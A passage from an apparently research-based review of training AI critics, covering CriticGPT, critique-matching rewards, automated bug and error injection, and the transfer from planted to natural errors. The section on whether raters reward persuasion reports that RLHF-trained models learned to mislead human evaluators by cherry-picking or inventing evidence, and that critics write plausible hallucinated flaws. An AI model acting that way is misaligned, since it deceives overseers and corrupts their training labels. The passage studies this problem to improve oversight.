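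In another experiment, CriticGPT, again without the search, reviewed a large number of answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

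The 24% refers only to answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% refers to "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding problems. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, reviewers would find problems in 6% of the total, the same as in an unaided second review of every answer, but they would check only a quarter as many. McAleese and colleagues do not report the share it flagged. The result is good evidence that the critic can direct reviewers to answers worth checking, and weaker evidence that it helps them judge those answers.

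In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues tested directly whether critiques help people judge code. They collected pairs of solutions to hard competition programming problems, in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Showing them a critique of each solution did not significantly improve their accuracy.

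The critic was an early version without the search procedure, and it wrote only one critique per solution. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve each problem, so McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation to spot the bugs. Still, this was their only test of whether critiques lead people to the right verdict. Elsewhere they assume that catching more bugs will produce better training labels.

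OpenAI did not put CriticGPT into everyday use. Trębacz and colleagues write that it was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their later reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, a measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on a rater's preference.

### Rewarding agreement with a written human critique

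A ranking doesn't record the rater's reasons. The contractor may have ranked a critique last because it described a crash that doesn't happen, but the reward model receives only the order. Several groups in 2026 have tried to learn from people's written reasons as well.

Generative reward models are critics that read two answers, write a critique of both and choose the better one. Developers usually reward such a model when its choice matches a human label. Because there are only two options, the model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that how closely a model's reasons agree with reference reasons helps predict how well it will work in later training, beyond what its accuracy on the labels predicts.

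Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compare the model's critique with one that a person wrote about the same two answers. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, extracts the core points from both texts, leaving out nitpicks, and measures their overlap. The measure is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

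Precision here is the share of the model's points that match the person's, and recall is the share of the person's points that the model found. The reward is then

$$
r = \begin{cases}
-1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format,}\\
0 & \text{if the choice is wrong,}\\
1 + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[F_1 > 0.5] & \text{if the choice is right,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the size of the bonus for a good critique. Suppose the person made two core points and the model makes three. If two match, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, so the model earns the bonus. If only one matches, F1 is 0.4 and it does not.

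Language models judged critiques more accurately when they compared core points with the human critique than when they were asked directly whether the critique was correct, which is the simpler method. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. GPT-5-mini gave the right answer for 42 of them when it compared core points and for 24 when it judged the critique directly. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer for 45 and 36, respectively. The sample is small, but the gap is large, plausibly because comparing two texts takes less expertise than finding out whether a criticism is true.

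Most preference datasets contain labels without written critiques. Of the 164,062 answer pairs in the main training set, 36,255 had a human critique. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another reward model, MetaRM, to predict the reward on the remaining pairs. They kept updating MetaRM during training because it became less accurate as the critic's writing changed. When they instead gave the bonus only where a human critique existed, the critic did worse than with no bonus.

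The critique reward modestly improved the smaller model's ability to choose the better answer. The model averaged 63.4% over all seven benchmarks with the reward and 61.6% without it. (The reported overall score of 64.8% matches the average of only six benchmarks.) The critiques also became more useful. When another model used them to revise programs, 87.2% of the revisions passed, compared with 82.3% for critiques from a model trained on choices alone.

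*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches each of the model's reasons to at most one human reason, so that a broad remark such as "the answer ignores the instructions" can't get credit for matching several. The paper gives more credit to matches near the top of the model's list and multiplies the resulting score by the reward for a correct choice. Compared with rewarding the choice alone, this raised the average on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a smaller model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one.

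Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turn human critiques into checklists. They train one model to write the key points that a good critique of two particular answers should contain, and a second model to check the critic's text against them. The checker marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the respective counts, the score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

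If a critique covers two of four key points, omits one and gets one wrong, it scores 4/7, or about 0.57. If it omitted the other two instead, it would score 4/6, or about 0.67. Misstating a key point therefore lowers the score more than leaving it out. However, the formula counts only points on the checklist, so a hallucinated flaw about something else doesn't affect the score. Such a flaw would lower the F1 score used by Wang and colleagues if it appeared among the core points.

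As in the earlier method, the critic earns this score only if it also chooses the right answer. If it chooses wrongly in every attempt in a group, GRPO has nothing to learn from. The critic then sees which of the checklist's key points one attempt missed or misstated, but not the correct choice, and rewrites that attempt. If it now chooses correctly, the new attempt replaces the old one and GRPO can learn from the group.

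Li and colleagues used 12,000 answer pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only labels. Rewarding only the choice gave an average accuracy across seven benchmarks of 65.9% with one base model and 67.4% with another. EnGRICH raised these averages to 69.2% and 70.3%. With the second base model, removing the checklist score from the reward increased the share of correct choices with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the model's critiques with human ones.

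They also ran the F1 method with MetaRM on the same data, and it did almost no better than rewarding only the choice. It averaged 66.3% with the first base model and 67.2% with the second, compared with 65.9% and 67.4% for rewarding only the choice. They used different base models and less data than the original work, so this is not an exact replication, but it is a reason to doubt that matching human critiques reliably improves accuracy by itself.

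EnGRICH's own results suggest the same. Li and colleagues keep training the checklist writer alongside the critic, rewarding checklists that rank the critic's attempts in the right order. Without this continued training, the average with the second base model falls to 66.7%, lower than when only the choice is rewarded. Human critiques provided a starting point, but the improvement depended on adapting the checklists to a much larger set of preference labels.

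### Do raters reward what persuades them?

The main objection to training on human comparisons is that people can only reward what seems right to them. If raters believe false but alarming comments, the reward model will learn to score such comments highly, and the critic will learn to write them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this effect in models that answer questions. They trained one model to choose an answer about a long passage and argue for it, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, people approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were barely more correct. In one of the question-answering experiments, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after, counting only questions that the model got wrong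 both times. The same measure rose by 18 percentage points for programs. The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence.

Although these models were defending their own answers and a critic attacks someone else's, the two kinds of argument are otherwise much alike. In both cases, a reader with limited time has to decide whether a confident claim is true. In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program and warned that the program imported a library under a name that could clash with an outdated, insecure one. It also warned that the program discarded a tag needed to check that nobody had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments is a hallucinated flaw, but a rater who does not know the library would have trouble telling which.

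A reference description answers part of the objection. The contractor writes it before comparing the critiques, so a critique can't change what the planted bug is. Besides the preference results, raters who had the descriptions found that CriticGPT mentioned planted bugs substantially more often than ChatGPT did. A critic that had learned only to sound convincing would not have improved on this measure.

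But the description covers only the planted bug, so a rater may well rank a critique that catches the bug and adds a plausible false claim above one that only catches the bug. When the critic reviews new code, no description is available, and the reward model must choose among 28 critiques by predicting which one a contractor would have preferred. Its predictions can repeat the contractor's mistakes. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT still often produced nitpicks and hallucinated flaws, though less often than ChatGPT.

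Comparing several critiques may give raters some protection against trusting a wrong one. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people when the model was wrong. Showing two contrasting outputs seemed to reduce this overreliance. CriticGPT's raters saw four critiques together, which could have had a similar effect. The reviewers of the "flawless" answers saw only one, so some of the problems they confirmed may have been persuasive false alarms.

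Comparing a critique with one written by a human extends the protection of a reference description to all the critique's main points. The human finishes writing before the critic starts, so the critic cannot persuade them. However, under the F1 reward, a true and important point that the human missed lowers precision just as a hallucinated flaw does.

In some subjects, critiques can't be checked against a planted bug or an agreed answer. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), experts rated 951 critiques of arguments in areas such as ethics and decision theory. They separately rated how central the disputed point is, how strongly the critique attacks it and whether the critique's claims are correct. When their ratings differed widely, they discussed why and could revise them. Even a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate, and some subjectivity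 remained.

One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This sounds right but fails, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes in with the premise that all her beliefs are true. Three experts rated the strength of the critique at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, while the AI model Claude Opus 4 rated it at 0.9.

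## Can a model plant the errors instead of a person?

Tampering by hand is slow. OpenAI's contractors needed months to produce the training data for CriticGPT, and they had to fit each bug to a particular answer. An injector, a model or program that plants errors automatically, is far cheaper. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) put about 50,000 bugs into 128 Python projects for $1,360 and roughly 20 hours of one person's work. They made the bugs to train models that repair code, but a critic could learn from the same data.

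How much the developers know about each error depends on how it got into the answer:

| How the flawed answer arises | Location | Error type | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule edits a correct answer | known | known | only what a template can supply |
| A model edits a correct answer, guided by a list of error types | known | the intended type | the model's own account |
| A model answers a slightly altered question | unknown | unknown | none, only "worse" |
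| A coding agent breaks something while adding a feature | somewhere in a large change | unknown | a failing test |
| A model tries to answer correctly and fails | unknown | unknown | none, only "wrong" |

### Fixed rules and lists of error types

A fixed rule makes the same kind of edit wherever it applies. SWE-smith has 13 such rules, which parse a function into a tree of its parts and then, for example, remove a loop, swap the two branches of an `if`, add 1 to a constant or replace one operator with another. In the correct version of the file-access function, a rule could change `!=` to `==`, so the function would refuse files inside "/safedir" and open files outside it. That bug is real but easy to spot. No such rule would replace the `commonpath` check with `startswith`, because that requires some understanding of what the check is for.

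A model can make subtler edits. Yang, Lieret and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini a working function and three suggestions drawn at random from a list of nine, such as mishandling an empty input or shifting an index by one. They asked it to introduce a subtle bug and explain it. They also told it not to reveal the bug in code comments, which it otherwise tended to do. A critic trained on such code could have scored well by reading the comments.

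In step-by-step reasoning, the injector also has to keep the later steps consistent with the error. If a solution says that 7 × 8 = 54 and the next line uses 56, the mismatch reveals the error. *GPRM* (2026) describes a teacher model that inserts a calculation error, an invalid inference or a contradiction at a chosen step. The method then carries the effect of the error through the later steps.

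### Answers to a slightly different question

Many requests have no calculation or line of code to corrupt. For these, *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) had a model write an ordinary answer, change the request into a closely related one with a different meaning, and write a good answer to the changed request. This second answer was treated as the worse answer to the original request. For the file-access function, the changed request might ask for the file's text instead of the opened file. An answer that returns the text could be wrong for the original request even if its path check were perfect.

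With this method, the model doesn't have to imitate bad work, which seems to help. When Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained a judge using altered questions, it scored 83.8 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, compared with 80.7 when they asked directly for a bad answer instead.

The label only marks which answer is worse, so the judge has to write the explanations. For each pair, the judge writes 15 assessments, and the researchers keep one whose verdict matches the label, if there is one. They train the judge on these assessments and repeat the process with the improved judge. Over five rounds, the score of a judge based on Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 75.4 to 88.3. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs reached 87.0.

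But nothing in this procedure establishes that the second answer really is worse. If each assessment agrees with the label with probability $p$, independently of the others, the pair survives with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^{15}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is 79%. So a pair usually stays in the training set even if the judge rejects its label nine times out of ten, and the assessment kept with it argues for the wrong side. Judging by the final scores, such pairs are probably too rare to do much damage.

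Knowing only which answer is worse is also enough for reinforcement learning if the reward depends only on the judge's choice. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges this way on 17,000 altered-question pairs and 5,000 pairs in which the worse answer was a model's failed attempt at a mathematics problem. Their larger judge chose correctly 69.6% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 67.9% for an earlier judge trained on the same pairs without generating new assessments during training.

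### Bugs in whole projects

Some injectors work on an entire codebase, and several of them don't tell the model to plant a bug. One SWE-smith method deletes the body of a function and has a model rewrite it from its description. Another has a model undo a change that the project's programmers made. About a third of these attempts break at least one test (35.0% and 33.8%, respectively). Fixed rules break at least one test in 40.2% of attempts, and a model told to plant a bug does so in 56.0%.

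In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used a coding agent, a model that can open files and run commands. They told it either to plant a bug or to add a feature, and kept the result if an existing test failed. They argue that bugs introduced by accident while adding a feature are more realistic, but these bugs are less precisely labelled. The average feature touched 4.2 files and its changes ran to about 4,400 tokens, compared with 1.3 files and 435 tokens for a deliberate bug. The error is somewhere in those changes, most of which may be correct. A model then writes a bug report from the failed test's output, but the report describes the symptom and may not identify the cause.

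Real repairs are another source of training examples, because reversing a repair shows how to break working code. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, fine-tuned a small model on 13,407 reversed repairs from 688 projects. In one version, the injector writes a plain-language plan specifying where to edit, what to change and what effect to expect. A second model carries out the plan without knowing that the edit is supposed to cause a bug. The plan could serve as a reference description because it names the cause of the bug. Other groups train injectors by reinforcement learning against a critic.

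This version produced a usable bug for 94.0% of its targets within five attempts, compared with 72.2% for the best configuration of SWE-smith's rewriting method. Even after 200 attempts per file, 88% of the usable edits from Chen and colleagues' method were different from one another.

### Did the edit make the answer wrong?

An injector's edit may leave the answer correct. Swapping the two sides of `!=` in the path check changes the text of the function but not what it does. Software engineers have faced this problem for decades, because they plant small faults in programs to check whether their tests detect them. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of such edits leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and no algorithm can identify all of them. If training rewards a critic for calling every altered answer wrong,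 these harmless edits teach it to report flaws that don't exist.

For code, the usual check is to run the project's tests before and after the edit. SWE-smith, BugPilot and SWE-at-Scale all keep an edit only if a test that used to pass now fails, which proves the behaviour changed. If every test still passes, the edit may be harmless or the tests may have a gap, and Yang, Lieret and colleagues say both happen. Suppose a project tests the file-access function only with "/safedir/notes.txt" and "/etc/passwd". The prefix bug passes both tests, so this filter would discard it. The filter keeps only bugs that the existing tests already catch, although a critic would be most useful for the bugs those tests miss.

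A failing test doesn't show that a bug is worth finding, either. Replacing the body of a function with `pass`, which does nothing, breaks plenty of tests, so Chen and colleagues also had people discard trivial edits.

A second model can look for harmless edits where tests are missing. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that such a checker had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47, and that simple preprocessing raised these to 0.95 and 0.96. If 200 of 1,000 edits are harmless, the checker without preprocessing finds 94 of them but also throws out 25 real errors, so 12% of the 881 edits left for training are harmless. With preprocessing, it finds 192 and throws out 10 real errors, so only 1% of the remaining edits are harmless.

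Formal logic allows the strictest check. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start from a chain of reasoning that a symbolic prover (a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules) has verified. They alter one step and use the prover to derive what would follow from it. For most error types, they also use the prover to check whether the altered step still follows from the earlier ones, and reject the example if it does.

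For example, the facts might be that Pip is a wren, all wrens are birds and all birds have feathers. The first step concludes that Pip is a bird. The check rejects changing this to "Pip has feathers" because the facts also imply that, so the edit doesn't introduce an error. It accepts "Pip is not a bird". Every example that passes the check has a known error type and a known first wrong step.

Chi and Wang trained models on these chains to score reasoning, and used the scores to pick the best of eight solutions to logic problems. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with one base model and from 56.7% to 61.5% with another. The skill transferred weakly to mathematics, where the F1 score on a test of finding errors in solutions rose from 4.1 to only 19.2 out of 100. Chi and Wang note that their templates limit the variety of errors and that the method suits subjects with an explicit logical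 form.

### The FormalRx pipeline from start to finish

*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these checks to train a critic that compares a mathematical statement in ordinary language with its translation into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation may be valid Lean and still state the wrong theorem. In one example, the original statement is about the product of two functions, $f \cdot g$, but the altered translation has their sum, $f + g$.

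They built the data in four steps:

1. They collected 17,825 statements with matching translations, 10,346 of them from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 compared each translation with a list of 28 error types, such as a missing premise or a misused "and" or "or". For every type that fitted, it wrote an altered translation and recorded the type, the location and an explanation. This produced 70,832 altered translations, about four per original.
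3. They compiled all of these with Lean, and 56,673 passed (80.0%).
4. Claude Sonnet 4, with a different prompt, compared each one with the clean original, classified the error again and wrote a new location, explanation and correction. The 52,521 that received a clear label went into the dataset.

Requiring translations to compile removes errors that Lean would report anyway, so the critic can't succeed by learning to spot invalid syntax. But compiling doesn't show that the meaning changed. For example, replacing "$n > 0$" with "$n \geq 1$" for a whole number compiles and leaves the meaning the same. Many of the rejected translations probably contained usable planted errors, since the main causes of failure were outdated syntax and clashing definitions.

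The checker therefore has to catch the harmless edits by comparing them with the original. This is easier than the critic's task, because the checker sees exactly what changed and only has to decide whether it matters. But the same model planted the errors and checked them, so if it misunderstands some feature of Lean, it can make the same mistake in both steps.

Experts who reviewed samples judged that the model had planted the error properly in 78.3% of 240 cases, and that its label check was right in 86.2% of another 240. In a separate sample of 200 examples, 98% had the correct error type. The 86.2% figure is probably the better guide to the quality of the explanations, because the label check also had to produce a location, reasons and a correction.

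Wang, Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 80% of the data, including the unaltered originals as examples of correct translations. They tested it on 7,030 statements that they had held back:

| Task | FormalRx-8B | Qwen3-8B before training | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict (F1) | 0.881 | 0.833 | 0.880 |
| Error type (F1) | 0.709 | 0.155 | 0.475 |
| Location (accuracy) | 75.0% | 39.8% | 73.9% |
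| Correction (accuracy) | 72.9% | 45.8% | 71.4% |

The verdict F1 scores can be misleading because three quarters of the test translations contain an error. A critic that called every translation wrong would score 0.855, higher than Qwen3-8B before training. The improvement is clearer on correct translations. The reported precision and recall imply that the model wrongly rejected about 66% of these before training and 18% afterwards.

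They also trained a model on errors from six fixed rules, such as changing a constant or an exponent. It detected only 5.3% of the flawed translations in the test, compared with 83.6% for FormalRx-8B. The comparison favours FormalRx-8B because the same injector produced both its training data and the test errors. Even so, the model trained on the six rules missed nearly every flawed translation, so it learned very little beyond those rules.

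The results on natural errors are much weaker. On a set of mistakes that experts had found in published translations, FormalRx-8B had an F1 of 0.596, up from 0.565 before training. On a second set it scored 0.502, slightly below the untrained model's 0.507. GPT-5-mini reached 0.740 on the first set without any special training. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that flawed translations are in the minority there but made up three quarters of the training data, which could well have hurt the verdicts. Neither set includes error types or locations, so nobody knows whether FormalRx-8B's large gains on those tasks carry over to natural errors.

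### Collecting failed attempts instead

Developers can also collect errors that models make naturally instead of planting them. They have a model attempt problems with known answers and keep the attempts that fail, which they can identify by comparing only the final answers. Weaker models and earlier versions of a model produce many failed attempts.

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) saved the solutions that a model wrote while learning mathematics by reinforcement learning. They showed each one to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, together with a correct solution. They told this model to write a step-by-step critique without mentioning the correct solution, and to finish with a verdict of true or false. They kept the critiques whose verdicts were right.

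A critique can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Yang, Guo and colleagues checked 30 critiques by hand from each of two datasets and found the content accurate in 80.0% and 76.7% of them. The example they print contains a mistake. The problem asks how many matches 16 teams must play so that among any three teams, two have met. The critique correctly replaces the answer 65 with 56, but it says that the graph of matches *not* played must never contain three unconnected teams. That condition applies to the graph of matches that were played.

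They trained critics on this data, first by imitation and then with a reward for correct verdicts. In the second stage, about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and the critic soon learned to call everything false. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. They then used the finished critics to weight the votes among 16 solutions to each problem. This raised accuracy from 55.7% with simple majority voting to 58.2% for a small solver, and from 61.8% to 63.0% for a larger one. Critics trained only by imitation did about as well as majority voting.

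The drawback of natural errors is that nobody knows where they are. An altered solution matches its original up to the planted error, so comparing the two reveals the first wrong step. A failed attempt may take a different route from the correct solution, so a difference between them need not be a mistake. Judging an attempt by its final answer can also mislabel it, because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right number.

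Simple arithmetic avoids most of these difficulties. In *Bootstrapping models to critique chain-of-thought rationales for n-digit arithmetic problems*, Sherburn, Saunders and Gray used a model's own workings, each with exactly one error. In one example, the model adds 65 and 62 but carries a 1 instead of a 0 and gets 137. The right critique identifies the wrong carry, and correcting it gives 127. They kept the critiques that led to the correct answer and trained on them. For one-digit problems, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer human examples than the direct approach. This shortcut isn't available for a failed proof, which may contain several errors or follow an idea that was wrong from the first line.

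## Do planted errors resemble the errors models make?

Developers plant errors as substitutes for the natural errors their models make. Planted errors might differ from natural ones in kind, severity or difficulty. These differences need not matter if a critic trained on planted errors also catches natural ones, which is called transfer. If transfer is poor, making planted errors more realistic may or may not improve it. The evidence comes from critics, models that repair code and older research on software testing, and it is mixed.

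### Severity, difficulty and kind

McAleese and colleagues compared bugs planted by their contractors with natural bugs in ChatGPT's code that a rater had already noticed and described. The planted bugs were more severe on average. They also seemed harder to find, because reviewers of the tampered code less often wrote a critique that others rated comprehensive. The researchers call the two kinds of bug "quite different" and list this among their key limitations.

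The natural bugs in this comparison are a biased sample because a person had already caught every one of them. Suppose half of ChatGPT's natural bugs are easy and half are hard, and raters notice 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Then 80% of the bugs they notice are easy. Planted bugs could therefore be harder than this set but no harder than ChatGPT's bugs in general. Raters also presumably report serious bugs more readily than trivial ones, so the bugs they overlook should be milder still. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much harder planted bugs are and understate how much more severe they are.

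Software engineers had seen a similar pattern much earlier. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, ran large collections of tests on eight programs. One, from the European Space Agency, had 38 real faults that its developers had corrected during testing and use. The other seven were small programs in which ten people had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. On average, a real fault made 14% of the tests fail, while a hand-planted fault made only 3.5% fail.

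However, the hand-planted faults had been filtered. Their makers discarded about 38% of the original set because 350 or more tests caught each one, and another 18% because they were too hard. OpenAI's rule that a critic must miss a bug at least once in three attempts also removes easy bugs. People who plant errors under such a rule will produce difficult ones, whether or not natural errors are difficult.

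Andrews and colleagues also made thousands of mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change made by a fixed rule. In the space agency's program, a random set of 100 tests caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults on average. The mutants were closer to the real faults in difficulty than the hand-planted faults were. But this was the only one of the eight programs with real faults, and those were again faults that somebody had found.

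Planted errors can also be easier than natural ones. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, collected four faulty programs for each of 127 programming tasks and asked models to repair them. Because the tasks and tests are the same throughout, only the origin of the bug varies. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were:

| Origin of the faulty program | Repaired without test output | Repaired with test output |
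|---|---|---|
| A person made one to four small edits to a correct solution | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| A person edited a model's wrong solution | 36.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tried to solve the task and failed | 19.7% | 44.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b tried to solve the task and failed | 17.3% | 50.4% |

A likely reason is that a lightly edited solution is otherwise correct, so the surrounding code shows what the program should do. A failed attempt may rest on a misunderstanding that affects the whole program. This would also explain why the test output helped with failed attempts but made no difference with planted bugs. In one task, the program has to sum the rows of a matrix, analyse the sums and plot the result. The bug a person planted changes the settings of the analysis and the plot, whereas both models summed the columns instead.

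These annotators were asked for realistic mistakes, while OpenAI's contractors were trying to write bugs that a critic would miss. This difference in instructions may well explain why the annotators' bugs were easier than natural errors and the contractors' bugs seemed harder. Repair also differs from criticism because the model has already been told that the program is wrong.

Sonwane and colleagues found that accidental bugs resembled bugs in human code more closely in type than deliberate ones did. They had a language model sort bugs into types. The bugs that a coding agent caused by accident while adding features were spread across the types much like bugs in human code. SWE-smith's bugs were mostly faulty logic and conditions, and the agent's deliberate bugs mostly involved inconsistent stored data or data shared by mistake.

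Part of this difference comes from the instructions. The prompt for deliberate bugs told the agent to focus on shared state, side effects and several references to the same object, which are close to the types that dominated. A prompt with a broader list might have produced a broader mix. By other measures, the accidental bugs resemble real ones least:

| | Real bugs | SWE-smith | Deliberate | Accidental |
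|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change, in tokens | 394 | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Average number of files changed | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Share that Claude Sonnet 4 repaired | 70.8% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |

The real bugs here come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing open-source software. It includes only problems that engineers judged solvable from the description, so these bugs are probably tidier than real bugs in general.

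### Errors that a small edit cannot reproduce

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examines whether mutants are a fair way to judge a set of tests. The researchers isolated 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, which total 321,000 lines of code, and generated 230,000 mutants of those programs.

For each real fault, they compared the developers' tests before and after someone added or strengthened a test to expose it. If the improved tests also caught a mutant that the old ones missed, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant. They found such a mutant for 73% of the real faults, but the link was often weak. When the new test ran no additional code, it caught only about two more mutants on average.

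That left 95 faults without a matching mutant. Better versions of the existing rules could have covered 25 of them, and new rules another seven. For the remaining 63, or about 17% of all the faults, Just and colleagues found no suitable rule. In 37 of these, the programmer had chosen a wrong or incomplete algorithm and had to rework it. Another seven came from code that should not have been there.

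Some of the others depended on context. In one, a program had a helper function that checked for missing data before using it, and a programmer forgot to call the helper in one place. A rule can delete the check inside the helper, but this affects every part of the program that relies on it, so the existing tests detect the error. They did not detect the real mistake, which affected only one line. In another, a programmer wrote `u * v == 0` to test whether either number was zero. The computer can store only numbers of limited size, so the product can come out as zero when neither number is.

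Even so, tests that caught more mutants generally caught more real faults. The correlation was usually moderate or strong, and in four of the five programs it was significantly stronger than the correlation between real faults caught and the amount of code the tests ran. This is good evidence for using planted errors to compare tests, and by extension critics, but weaker evidence for training critics on them. A test that lacks a sixth of real error types can still rank critics correctly, but a critic trained on the same errors gets no practice with the missing types. People and language models can plant some errors that fixed rules can't, such as a wrong algorithm, but only if someone thinks to ask for them.

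### Does training on planted errors help with natural ones?

McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT without its search procedure improved over ChatGPT on both planted and natural bugs, but more on planted bugs, the kind it had trained on. They report that it learned not to mention many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. Training with a reward model could easily have this effect, because a comment about a type of error that contractors seldom plant will seldom match the known bug, and raters are more likely to treat it as a nitpick.

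The size of the gap is hard to judge because the two measures differ. Raters checked whether critiques mentioned the known planted bug, whereas for natural bugs they checked whether critiques missed any severe problem, which is a stricter test. The preference results are also hard to interpret. Raters favoured model critiques over human ones by a wider margin on planted bugs than on natural ones, but the human critics also did better on the natural bugs.

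Every version of CriticGPT beat the ChatGPT model with a similar training budget on both planted and natural bugs, even though the researchers had picked the ChatGPT version that was best at catching planted bugs. So training on planted errors did transfer to natural errors, though not completely. People had already noticed all of these natural errors. The only test on errors that a person had missed was the review of "flawless" answers, most of which did not involve code.

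Transfer was much weaker for FormalRx-8B, the critic of mathematical translations, whose verdicts on natural errors barely changed. It was far smaller than CriticGPT and learned by imitation alone, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they show that good results on planted errors can't replace a test on natural ones.

Sonwane and colleagues tested whether more natural bugs make better training data for repairing code. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,621 successful repairs by Claude Sonnet 4, then on about 1,200 more repairs of a single type of bug. Before the extra training, the model solved 49.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Training on repairs of deliberate bugs left this score unchanged, while repairs of SWE-smith's bugs raised it to 50.5% and repairs of accidental bugs to 51.9%.

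The last gain amounts to about ten of the 500 tasks. With a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, the same extra training lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs raised it to 42.2%. The accidental bugs were also larger and harder, so their naturalness may not explain the improvement. These results give at most mild support to the idea that resemblance helps.

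The sharpest drop from planted to natural errors comes from small classifiers. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained models to find Python bugs that consist of a wrong variable, a wrong operator or two swapped arguments. Earlier detectors of this type had scored above 90% on planted bugs but were nearly useless on real projects. To find out why, they tested one wrong-variable classifier on three sets of code:

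1. On planted bugs made in the same way as its training data, and an equal number of correct functions, it was nearly perfect.
2. When they replaced the planted bugs with real ones from GitHub, its precision fell by 7 percentage points and its recall by 56.
3. When they also added a realistic amount of correct code, its precision fell to 3%.

The drop in recall shows that the real bugs were different. The later collapse in precision has another cause, which is that most code is correct. If a share $b$ of the functions has a bug, and the classifier flags a share $r$ of the faulty functions and a share $f$ of the correct ones, its precision is

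$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

He and colleagues trained one model only on planted bugs. It flagged about 35% of the faulty functions and, by the reported figures, about 5.4% of the correct ones. Its precision would be 87% on a test set split equally between faulty and correct functions, but was 3.4% on their realistic test set, where one function in 184 had a bug. Even perfectly realistic planted errors wouldn't prevent such low precision if the training data contained too little correct code. The same applies to critique models, whose training data often consists mostly of flawed answers.

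### Covering the model's errors was not enough

If planted errors fail because they differ from the errors models make, the obvious solution is to plant errors that match. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using tasks simple enough to measure the match exactly. They tested three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, on multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

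They first trained ordinary models on correct step-by-step workings and looked at the mistakes these models made. From the multiplication mistakes, they derived six types of error. The examples below are wrong answers to the step 9872 + 86380, which should give 96252:

| Error type | Example | Share of errors in addition steps | Share in other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a 1 that isn't there, or omit one that is | 106252 | 50% | 0% |
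| Add a random number from −10 to 10 | 96259 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Add a random number from −100 to 100 | 96315 | 2.5% | 5% |
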